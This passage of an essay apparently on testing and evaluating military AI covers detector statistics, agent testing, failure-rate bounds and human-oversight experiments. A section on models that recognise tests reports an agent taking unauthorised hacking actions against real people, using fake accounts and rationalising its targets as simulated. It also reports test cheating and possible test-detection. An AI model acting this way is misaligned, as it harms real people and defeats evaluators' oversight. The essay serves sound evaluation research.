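| Clear day | 800 | 760 (95%) | 8 (1%) |
| Rain | 100 | 60 (60%) | 7 (7%) |
| Poor video link | 50 | 25 (50%) | 5 (10%) |
| Camouflage and decoys | 50 | 15 (30%) | 10 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 860 (86%) | 30 (3%) |

The vendor could truthfully advertise that its detector finds 86% of military lorries. If the testers had filmed equal numbers in each condition, the same detector would have averaged about 59%. The average depends on the mix of conditions, which is one reason the vendor should not choose the mix. This detector would fail a contract that allowed mistakes on only 2% of civilian lorries in rain, but it would pass one that allowed 3% overall. The figures for the rarer conditions are less precise because they come from far fewer lorries.

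### Anduril's failures and the missing rates

Even a careful test will leave something out, so a buyer should also look for failures in other people's trials and in the field. Anduril's failures have had more publicity than most. In November 2025, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that an Altius drone had nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground during an Air Force test that month, and that a second had spiralled to earth in a separate test. Earlier in the Ukraine war, Anduril had sent about 40 Ghost reconnaissance drones to Ukraine, where they struggled against Russian jamming. One of Reuters' sources said the company had misunderstood how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation could disrupt flight plans.

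Most of these were problems with aircraft and navigation and reveal little about AI. An incident with drone boats is more relevant because the boats used Lattice, Anduril's command software. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarised The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), reports that more than a dozen boats automatically went idle in May 2025 because they had not followed their instructions. Stopping may have been the safest response, but a commander who needed the boats in a battle would have lost the use of all of them at once.

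Anduril told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests, and that failures are an intentional part of testing. It gave a longer answer in a blog post, which Chomsky quotes in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. It said that early in the war many drones had hit rates of only 10 to 15% under heavy electronic attack, and that it had redesigned Ghost with Ukrainian advice. It also said that several uncrewed boats had needed a tow to shore because of a software fault, and that it had fixed the fault before testing resumed. This was probably the same incident.

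Anduril has a point about testing, since a company that never crashed a prototype would probably be testing too gently. But a buyer needs a failure rate, and neither Anduril nor Reuters provides one. Reuters could not determine how many Altius flights had failed. Anduril said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours but did not give the results. It also said that an Army brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" against an opposing force than units without the newer Ghost X, but the quoted passages do not define effectiveness.

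DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the latest from the Pentagon's operational test office, does little to fill this gap. Its introduction discusses AI, but mostly in general terms. The office supports designed experiments and wants testers to measure operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. Neither Maven Smart System nor NGC2 has its own entry in the report's lists of department-wide and Army programmes. However, Maven was not yet a formal programme that fiscal year, and the office may have examined either system under another heading or in classified work.

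The office also wants to use more data from contractors' tests, and to reduce or eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. This could find faults earlier and save money. But unless the office helps choose the conditions for the contractors' tests, it will be evaluating platforms under conditions that their sellers picked.

### Why agents are harder to test

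A detector receives an image and returns a label, while an agent (an AI model connected to tools and memory) may take dozens of steps to complete a task, each affecting the next. In June 2026, the Department of Defense launched Agent Network, a programme in which agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

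*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such testing could establish. It collects 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and examines what each practice assumes about the system under test. It identifies eight assumptions that hold less well for AI agents.

| What testers usually assume | Why an agent may break the assumption |
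|---|---|
| Testers can sort behaviour into classes and try one example from each | Two tasks that look alike can lead to very different actions |
| Testers can specify the inputs | The agent decides what to search for and read |
| The connected tools and data sources are known before fielding | The agent may gain new tools, or other agents to work with |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | An early difference changes the later steps, and memory can carry over between trials |
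| Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory can change its behaviour without a new software version |
| The goal stays the same | The agent may reorder its priorities as events unfold |
| Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents pass each other free text, and sound parts may not fit together |
| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | The agent may work too fast, or in too complicated a way, for anyone to follow |

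In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent maintains a shared picture of the sea around a group of warships. It chooses which sources to query from radar, aircraft, underwater sensors and allied reports. If testers want to know how bad weather affects the picture, they face a problem: the agent may query different sources in bad weather, so they cannot easily tell whether a mistake came from the weather or from the agent's choice. They would have to record every query and repeat some trials with a fixed set of sources.

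The agent also preserves the picture when one officer takes over from another, but it passes on its own guesses together with observations, without marking which is which. If it guessed on Monday that a contact was a fishing boat, an officer on Wednesday might think a sensor had confirmed this. A one-hour test that starts with an empty memory would miss the problem, so testers should also start some trials with a memory built up over several days.

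In another scenario, an agent helps staff plan a campaign. It assigns supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents and combines their answers. Each answer may be good by itself, but the strike plan might have a unit in the north on Tuesday while the supply plan has it in the south. Testing the three agents separately would not reveal this conflict. Two headquarters that give the system the same problem may also get different plans, even if neither made a mistake. Testers therefore have to run each problem many times and grade the combined plan each time.

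Testers have to mark the steps an AI agent takes as well as the plan it produces, because it might reach a good plan after opening files it had no permission to read, or by finding the marking scheme. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability.

Reading every step of an agent's run takes people a long time, so some testers use another AI model as a judge. Richard and colleagues cite research in which no such judge did well on every kind of task. In other research, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions the same raised a judge's false positive rate by up to 90%. An AI judge can help pick out the runs that people should read, but it shouldn't decide whether a targeting agent passes.

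The paper has important limits. Richard and colleagues relied on public documents and about a dozen interviews with people they found through personal contacts, and classified programmes may have already solved some of these problems. They ran no experiments, and mostly inferred that agents strain the usual methods by comparing what those methods assume with how agents work. The inference is convincing for an agent with all the properties they describe, but a buyer can choose an agent without some of those properties. An agent that works alone, with a fixed list of tools and no lasting memory, breaks fewer of the assumptions. It would also be less useful, since the agent on the warships needs its memory to do its job. Richard and colleagues themselves think that testers can still support narrower claims about a limited mission.

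### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods depend on the system behaving in a test as it would in service. A language model may infer that it is being tested, which an object detector cannot do. In April 2026, UK AISI described an agent that it had confined to an isolated test environment. Despite the precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of a staff member and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

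In a more serious case in July, UK AISI gave agents built on several models a hacking challenge and ran it 122 times. UK AISI found that in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Of the 19 actions it counted, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from an OpenAI model. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published on 23 October, reports no real-world harm.

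For that investigation, the institute recreated the situation in a simulation. Researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. They also edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

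*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most prominent case. A tester therefore can't rely on asking a model what it would do, or whether it thinks a situation is real.

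Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that when Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the record, Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about the reason. The newer models could have been trained better, or they could have detected that they were in a test. A buyer would see the same good score in both cases, but only better training would make the model safer in service.

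These were hacking tests with Anthropic's usual safeguards switched off, and they did not involve a military platform. Anthropic said that its monitoring would have flagged the behaviour immediately. But armed forces should take the problem seriously, because they spend much more time on exercises than on fighting. An agent might behave cautiously only when a message contains the word "exercise". Worse, an agent might mistake a real operation for an exercise and propose a strike it would otherwise have advised against.

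Testers can replay recorded traffic from real operations on a test copy of the platform, so that invented unit names and overly neat coordinates do not reveal to the agent that it is being tested. They can also run the same case with and without signs of an exercise and compare what the agent does. If it does something forbidden, they should count that as a failure even if it reasoned that nothing was real. Järviniemi and colleagues give evaluators similar advice.

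More realistic tests also need stronger barriers. If the agent cannot tell that a strike order is part of a test, the testers have to make sure the order can reach only a simulator.

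## Working out how much testing is enough

A platform that passes every trial may still fail in service. Its highest plausible failure rate depends mainly on the number of trials and is simple to calculate. The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use and are independent, meaning that the result of one trial does not change the probability of failure in the next.

### The limit after a faultless test

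Suppose a platform fails in a proportion *p* of cases. It gets through one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The tester then looks for the failure rate at which a faultless test would be unlikely. By convention, "unlikely" means a probability of 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, and *n* is more than about 30, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is close to 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than the limit, fewer than 5% of such tests would be free of failures. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* because some were reporting complication rates of zero.

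A vendor who gives 20 faultless demonstrations has shown only that the failure rate is probably below 13.9%. A platform that fails on average once in every 20 runs would still pass all 20 demonstrations 36% of the time.

| Claim to support at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 | 473 |
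| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

One failure raises the number of tests needed because the tester has to add the probability of exactly one failure, *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n*−1), to the probability of none, and the total must still be no more than 5%.

The same perfect test result can be strong evidence for one safety claim and almost worthless for another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of a model that handles all 520 harmful requests in a test safely. A model that gave harmful answers to 1 in 100 such requests would pass this test only 0.5% of the time, but one that gave them to 1 in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time.

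When a test does produce failures, the tester should report a confidence interval, a range of failure rates that fit the result reasonably well. In rain, the invented lorry detector from the previous section labelled seven of 100 civilian lorries as military, which gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 14%. Its overall rate was 3% across 1,000 lorries, with an interval of about 2% to 4.3%. A contract that sets a 3% limit therefore has to specify whether the limit applies to the measured rate or to the upper end of the interval. This detector would pass only if the limit applied to the measured rate.

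### When 3,000 trials are worth 510

Testers usually get thousands of trials by repeating a smaller set of scenarios with small changes. For example, they might run 60 scenarios 50 times each, which makes 3,000 trials. If a detector handles a lorry under a bridge at noon, it will probably handle the same lorry at five past twelve, so the second run adds little evidence.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to work on surveys by Kish in 1965. For groups of *m* trials, it is 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where the correlation *ρ* measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Dividing 3,000 by 5.9 gives an effective sample size of about 510. If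 none of the trials failed, the upper limit would be roughly 1 in 170 instead of 1 in 1,000. Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the zero-failure formula is an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

A correlation of 0.1 may well be too low for AI. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, so its 2,400 answers gave only as much information as 407 independent ones. Agents can be even more repetitive. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks. The agent failed 83 tasks every time, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on the other 35. Repeating a task shows how consistent an agent is on that task, but little about how it would do on a new one.

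Simulated runs have the same problem because they share a simulator. If it draws shadows too sharply, every run has that error, and a million more runs will not show how well the detector works with real shadows. Prompts written from one template also tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, pressing the same greyed-out approval button 1,000 times gives about as much evidence as pressing it once.

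Kaur argues that an expert who attacks a safeguard classifier with 100 requests, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different person or a fresh random start, with nothing carried over from the first, including an agent's memory.

Testers can usually fix this by running more scenarios with fewer repeats of each. At the same correlation, 1,500 scenarios run twice each would be equivalent to about 2,700 independent trials. Testers can't estimate the correlation of failures from a test in which nothing failed, so before they see the result they need to choose either a figure from earlier tests or a cautious assumption.

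### What testing alone cannot show

Two papers from 1993 show how quickly the required testing becomes impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. It would average about 10 billion hours between failures, so seeing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

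Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. An observer with no earlier opinion who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failure can expect only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. The observer could conclude that it would probably last a million hours only if they had been almost as confident of that before the test.

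Few buyers would demand that a targeting platform fail no more than once in a billion hours, but even much weaker claims are hard to test because trials with real vehicles and officers are slow. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 trials would take about 30,000 trials with no failures. At 10 minutes each, those trials would take about 5,000 hours, or well over two years of 40-hour weeks.

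Adding a second AI model to check the first helps less than it seems to. If each missed one dangerous error in 1,000 and their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same error only once in a million. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this kind of assumption by running 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for everybody. Two detectors and the officer checking them may all misidentify the same mud-covered lorry.

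Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some practitioners they respect regard putting probabilities on design faults as a waste of effort and a temptation to self-delusion. They reply that anyone who prefers one way of building software to another is already judging which will fail less often, so it is better to make the uncertainty explicit. This seems right, provided the number is stated with its assumptions. They also reject the fixed limits, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, that people often attribute to their earlier paper. How much testing can establish depends on the system and the money available.

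### Four ways to support a stronger claim

Vendors and testers can add other evidence to a test, but each kind depends on an assumption that somebody has to check.

**Prior evidence.** A platform with years of good service deserves more trust than a new one with the same test result. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) argues for including such knowledge in the calculation, because it is "better to be candid than conservative". Doing so assumes that the earlier product and its conditions of use were similar enough to the new ones. Maven's record in Afghanistan would have been a poor guide to its performance in the Philippines. A company's record with other products also gives only limited support. By a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, if a company's method has produced eight successful products out of eight, and nothing else is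 known, the chance that the ninth will succeed is 90%, which is far too low to support a claim of one failure in 10,000.

**Formal proof of small components.** A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, so it doesn't rely on testing a sample. It suits small pieces of software, such as one that refuses any strike order without a valid approval. Richard and colleagues describe a similar checker for agents, which blocks a forbidden action at the point where the model's output would become a command to a tool. Johnson and Butler point out in *Design for Validation* that such proofs are practical only if engineers design the system to allow them. The proof assumes that the formal rule expresses what the commander meant, that every order passes through the checker, and that the surrounding hardware and software work as described. This method can't prove that a detector recognises military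 lorries, because nobody can define a military lorry exactly in terms of pixels.

**Simulation checked against field data.** Computers can now run tests that were impractical in 1993. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledge this, but note that it leaves doubt about the test equipment and the software that decides whether each answer is correct. Repeating some simulated cases in the field reduces this doubt, but the size of the field sample limits how much. If a detector made no mistakes in a million simulated trials and none in 299 real ones, the real trials alone would still be compatible with a failure rate of almost 1%. Any stronger claim depends on the simulator reproducing the rare conditions that the field trials missed.

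**Limits on the conditions of use.** A claim about parked lorries on clear days in one region needs much less evidence than a claim about all vehicles everywhere. Makers of self-driving cars already define the roads, weather and speeds a car is designed for. The definition should also include how often each condition occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows that without this, two competent testers could score the same image classifier at 94% and 86% because they chose different proportions of cats and dogs. This approach works only if the conditions stay within the limits or somebody notices when they do not. Richard and colleagues warn that military conditions are harder to specify than driving conditions, partly because an enemy is trying to change them.

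Designers can also rely less on any one piece of software. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, did not let safety assessments assume that critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however confident its makers were. A plant that needed better protection had to get it from separate safety systems. An armed force could similarly require a second source of intelligence that does not pass through the AI.

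### Setting the pass mark from the harm

A pass mark should start from the harm a failure would cause, how often the failure could occur and what else might prevent the harm. Suppose an armed force expects its detector to examine 10,000 civilian lorries during a campaign. Based on earlier tests, it expects analysts and officers to catch 95% of the cases where the detector labels a civilian lorry as military. It decides that, on average, no more than one civilian lorry may be approved as a target. The detector may then mislabel at most 20 of the 10,000, or 1 in 500. Showing that it meets this limit takes 1,497 trials with civilian lorries, all without error.

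At the invented detector's 3% error rate, 15 misidentified civilian lorries would get past the human check. If people caught only 80% of the errors, the detector's maximum tolerable error rate would fall to 1 in 2,000, and the test would need almost 6,000 faultless trials. The calculation also assumes that people are no worse at spotting the detector's mistakes in fog or darkness, when it probably makes more of them. A careful force would use the catch rate from the worst conditions it expects. Choosing a tolerable number of such errors is uncomfortable, and the force would still have a duty to take care over each strike.

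A strict test can also reject a good product. A detector that mislabelled 1 lorry in 5,000, ten times better than required, would have about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 1,497 trials and so failing a test that allows none. If the force planned about 2,370 trials and allowed one mistake, it would have only about an 8% chance of rejecting this detector, with the same protection against accepting a bad one. The extra trials may be worth paying for if soldiers need the product.

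Kaur offers a way to account for the harm caused by delay. The buyer estimates how many times worse it would be to field an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. Suppose the estimate is 100 times, and the buyer initially thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers once in 100 requests or once in 200. The buyer would then need to see 915 independent requests without a harmful answer before accepting the model. If both rates were 10 times lower, the buyer would need 9,204. Armed forces may reasonably choose a lower ratio than a civilian regulator, because going without a useful system can also lead to deaths. But they should write the ratio down so that others can dispute it.

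The force has to settle all of this before testing, because a standard chosen afterwards can make almost any result look acceptable. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests a method of evaluating AI, found no false alarms in 20 cases, which put the upper confidence limit on the false-alarm rate at 13.9%. It reported this as a pass because it had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand. With a tolerance of 10%, the same result would have failed.

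Changing the number of trials midway can make a bad platform more likely to pass. Suppose a force plans 2,995 faultless trials to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, but one trial fails. The vendor suggests continuing to 4,740 trials, where the table allows one failure. If the platform's true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, allowing this extension would raise its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

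Testers who want to look at results as they arrive need a method designed for it. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed one in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. It lets testers check after every run and stop at any time, and it estimates an upper limit on the chance that the next run will reveal a *new kind* of failure. On records of real coding agents, it gave tighter limits than a simpler standard method. It requires test tasks that represent real use, or a known way to correct for the difference, and it does not measure how harmful the undiscovered failures would be. A force could use it to decide when to stop looking for new problems, then test the failure rate separately.

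The plan should also specify what happens when the vendor repairs a fault. The safest rule is to start the count again, because a repair can introduce a new fault. Vendors may find this harsh, but repairs bring diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated time between failures was less than four times as long after the 130th failure as after the 40th, although reaching the 130th had taken nearly 12 times as much testing as reaching the 40th.

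## Testing whether the human really decides

The pass mark for the lorry detector assumed that analysts and officers would catch 95% of its mistakes. Nobody can know whether they will without testing them. Even if a platform holds every strike order until an officer clicks "approve", the officer may click without looking.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that software which recommends targets has attracted little scrutiny because of a flawed presumption that it leaves people in charge. Toh and Ayoub (2026) warn in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, that operators may become too willing to defer to the software, although they generally have a duty to verify its targets independently. The report does not measure this tendency, but several experiments have tried to, with mixed results.

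### Approval and effective control

An officer has formal control over a strike if it cannot go ahead without their approval, but they have effective control only if their own judgment can change what happens. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) quotes conditions for effective control listed by Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London. The person needs adequate information about the target, the system and the context, and enough time to intervene. Operators need training, and the system has to be predictable, reliable and properly tested. Richard and colleagues add the authority to intervene and a workload that one person can manage.

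Any of these conditions can fail even when the approval step works perfectly. In the case of the parked lorry, the officer may see only a language model's summary, or may have the full video but only 20 seconds to decide. An officer with little experience of drone footage may watch all of it and still not recognise a farm lorry. A captain may hold the approver's role in the software but not feel able to stop a strike that a general wants.

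Refusing also has to be a practical option. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation, a busy officer has a reason to approve. If the platform keeps passing a refused target to other officers, one of them will probably approve it eventually. A tester can find both problems in an afternoon by timing the two choices and resubmitting some refused targets.

The approval rate is a poor measure of human control. Richard and colleagues point out that approvals become more common both when a system improves and when approving becomes a habit. They suggest recording each refusal and the reason for it. This is sensible, though the platform should then ask for a reason for approvals too, so that refusing is not the harder choice. They go too far in arguing that a system whose recommendations are almost always approved has in effect taken over the decision. If 99 in 100 recommendations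 are right, careful and careless officers will both approve about 99 of them, and will differ only when a recommendation is wrong.

### Patriot and Aegis

Automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because the system gave no warning (an error of omission). People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

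Two American air defence systems have produced deadly examples of both tendencies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide missiles to shoot them down. They can fire automatically while a person watches or wait for a person's order, but the two services use them very differently.

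The Army preferred Patriot's automatic mode because it was faster. The Army's 2002 guidance made that mode the default and warned that operators had very little time to decide about an incoming ballistic missile. Critics later found that the training had emphasised rote drills over judgment. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and had a human in the loop in the ordinary sense, but that person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target.

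Automation bias was only part of the explanation. In its 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board described a chain of human and technical failures and also blamed the displays, software and operating procedures. An operator whose screen shows a hostile missile and little else has few grounds to disagree.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help identify a contact on Aegis, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might be faulty. But in 1988 the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, had shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew would have done better to trust Aegis, which had correctly identified a civilian aircraft that was climbing. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and reported a military aircraft that was descending.

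CSET's comparison makes a good case that training and procedures shape how people use a system, but it rests on a handful of incidents. The missions also differ, since a crew defending against ballistic missiles may have no time to hear several sailors' opinions. These cases aren't enough to calculate how often an officer will catch a mistake, but they do suggest that two units with identical software could get quite different results. A test with the vendor's trained operators or another country's officers is therefore a poor substitute for testing the unit that will use the platform.

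### What the experiments found

The largest experiment used civilians. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person completed ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, then suggested an answer, and the participant could switch to it or keep their first answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomized whether the suggestion was right.

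People switched 23% of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more.

However, switching answers is not always a mistake, because half-informed people should often take advice. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, barely better than chance. The experiment therefore shows who tends to change their mind, but not how many errors a trained officer would miss.

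In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison covers only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI is wrong, the paper's statistical model predicts that 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of civilians would follow it.

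This is encouraging, although one cadet in 12 still abandoned a judgment they could have verified. The cadets were better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the civilians, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Another weakness is that the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before ChatGPT was available.

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and interprets this as algorithm aversion. These figures are probably much too high. The totals (516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians) are close to the number of *all* easier rounds with AI advice. The 44.4% therefore seems to include cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch.

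Another result matters more for vendors' claims. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described their adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested than when they described it as still being tested. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is reasonable if the description is true. But if a vendor exaggerates how well it has tested a product, officers may check the output less carefully, which could let more errors through.

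An Israeli study found no automation bias. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from AI than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information removed the difference, and he warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

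One limitation of the study is that participants knew researchers were watching. A reader made this point in a comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the study. The reader also quoted the paper's mention of reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved some AI suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, however, think early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong.

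A more basic limitation is that willingness to approve doesn't measure skill at spotting errors. Officers could approve fewer AI targets than human ones and still approve the wrong ones. The finding about detailed information is ambiguous for the same reason. Extra detail can help an officer check the recommendation, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which explanations made people rely on a system too much, partly because its answers seemed more plausible. To tell these effects apart, researchers would have to attach equally detailed explanations to right and wrong recommendations.

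An Australian experiment did include known errors. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes how 81 trainee officers controlled a simulated gun while watching 12 short videos. In each, a stranger appeared with either a rifle or something harmless, such as a phone or camera. Some videos had correct AI labels, some had wrong ones and some had none. The labels made no detectable difference to whether the trainees shot the right people, but an experiment with such a small group could have missed a small effect. The trainees could also see the rifle or phone for themselves, while an officer in a headquarters may have to judge a dot on a map.

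In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed more senior people, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Their trust in AI depended on things like its precision, human control and international oversight. But the survey measured only attitudes, and an officer who is cautious on a questionnaire may be less cautious when tired and on duty.

These studies suggest that officers do not automatically obey AI, and that conditions affect how much they rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched more often if they had done badly in practice, and the Australians ignored labels when they trusted what they saw themselves. According to a review that Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, people also make more such errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. None of the experiments followed officers through a long shift with a platform that had been right all week,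 probably the situation in which they are most likely to miss a mistake.

### A planted-error test

In a planted-error test, testers mix recommendations they know are wrong with real ones and measure how many of the wrong ones the reviewers catch. The testers need a test copy of the platform and cases whose true answer they know, such as the vehicles they tracked by satellite when they tested the detector.

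They should compare three arrangements:

- **People alone.** Officers see the video and other sources, with no AI recommendation.
- **AI alone.** The testers treat every recommendation as the final decision.
- **People with AI.** Officers see the same sources and the recommendation, as they would in service.

No officer should see the same case twice, and the order of the arrangements should vary so that practice does not favour one of them. The evaluation harness the Pentagon requested in March 2026 is supposed to support such comparisons.

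Testers can easily leave out the first arrangement, in which officers work without AI, because nobody plans to work that way any more, but they cannot interpret the result without it. Suppose officers with AI reject 80 of 100 civilian lorries that the platform has wrongly nominated as targets. If officers without AI reject 92 of the same lorries, the recommendations are making officers' decisions worse, and the testers have measured automation bias directly. If officers without AI reject only 78, the lorries are hard to recognise, and better video would help more than training officers about trust in machines.

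The AI-alone result shows whether the officers improve on the software. They may not, given research Lushenko cites in which people and AI together did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. If the budget allows, a fourth group could see the same recommendations under a human analyst's name, as in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. This would show whether officers defer to machines in particular or to any confident colleague.

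The planted errors should resemble mistakes the platform actually makes. One recommendation might label a farm lorry as military. Another might use yesterday's video of a lorry that has since left, give the coordinates of the building next door, or cite an intelligence report that does not exist. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, which the West Point experiment could not measure. For example, the platform's list of nearby civilian sites might leave out a clinic that is clearly visible on the map.

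Every planted error needs a clue that a careful officer could find. Testers can add a few errors with no clue, but they should report those separately, because even a careful officer could not catch them.

The proportion of errors matters as much as their content. If half the recommendations are wrong, officers will soon suspect everything and catch far more errors than they would in service. At a realistic error rate of 5%, planting 100 errors takes 2,000 recommendations. At ten recommendations an hour, that is 200 hours, or about 17 shifts of 12 hours. A vendor or a busy headquarters will be tempted to shorten the test to a morning by raising the error rate, which will inflate the catch rate. Even in the longer test, officers will know that somebody is checking them, so the testers should treat the catch rate as optimistic.

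The testers then vary the time available for each target, for instance 15 minutes, three minutes or 30 seconds. They compare the first hours of a shift with the last, and in some sessions they have a commander message the officers to ask why approvals are taking so long. If refusals fall after those messages but the recommendations are no better, the officers lack the authority or confidence to refuse.

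Testers should use screen recordings to see what each officer opens before deciding, and for how long. An officer who approves a correct target without opening any of the evidence was lucky, and testers should record that approval as unexamined. Asking for a reason after each refusal also helps. An officer who rejects a mislabelled farm lorry because "the picture is blurry" has caught the error by accident and may approve the next one if the picture is sharp.

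### What a catch rate of 80% means

Suppose officers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 71% to 87%. This result fails the rewritten "human in the loop" claim, which required officers to reject at least 90. It is also well below the 95% assumed in the detector's pass mark.

If the platform makes 1,000 recommendations and 5% are wrong, officers with a catch rate of 80% stop 40 of the 50 errors and approve 10. At the two ends of the interval for the catch rate, they would approve seven or 14. This range covers only the uncertainty about the catch rate, and the number in any particular batch would vary more by chance.

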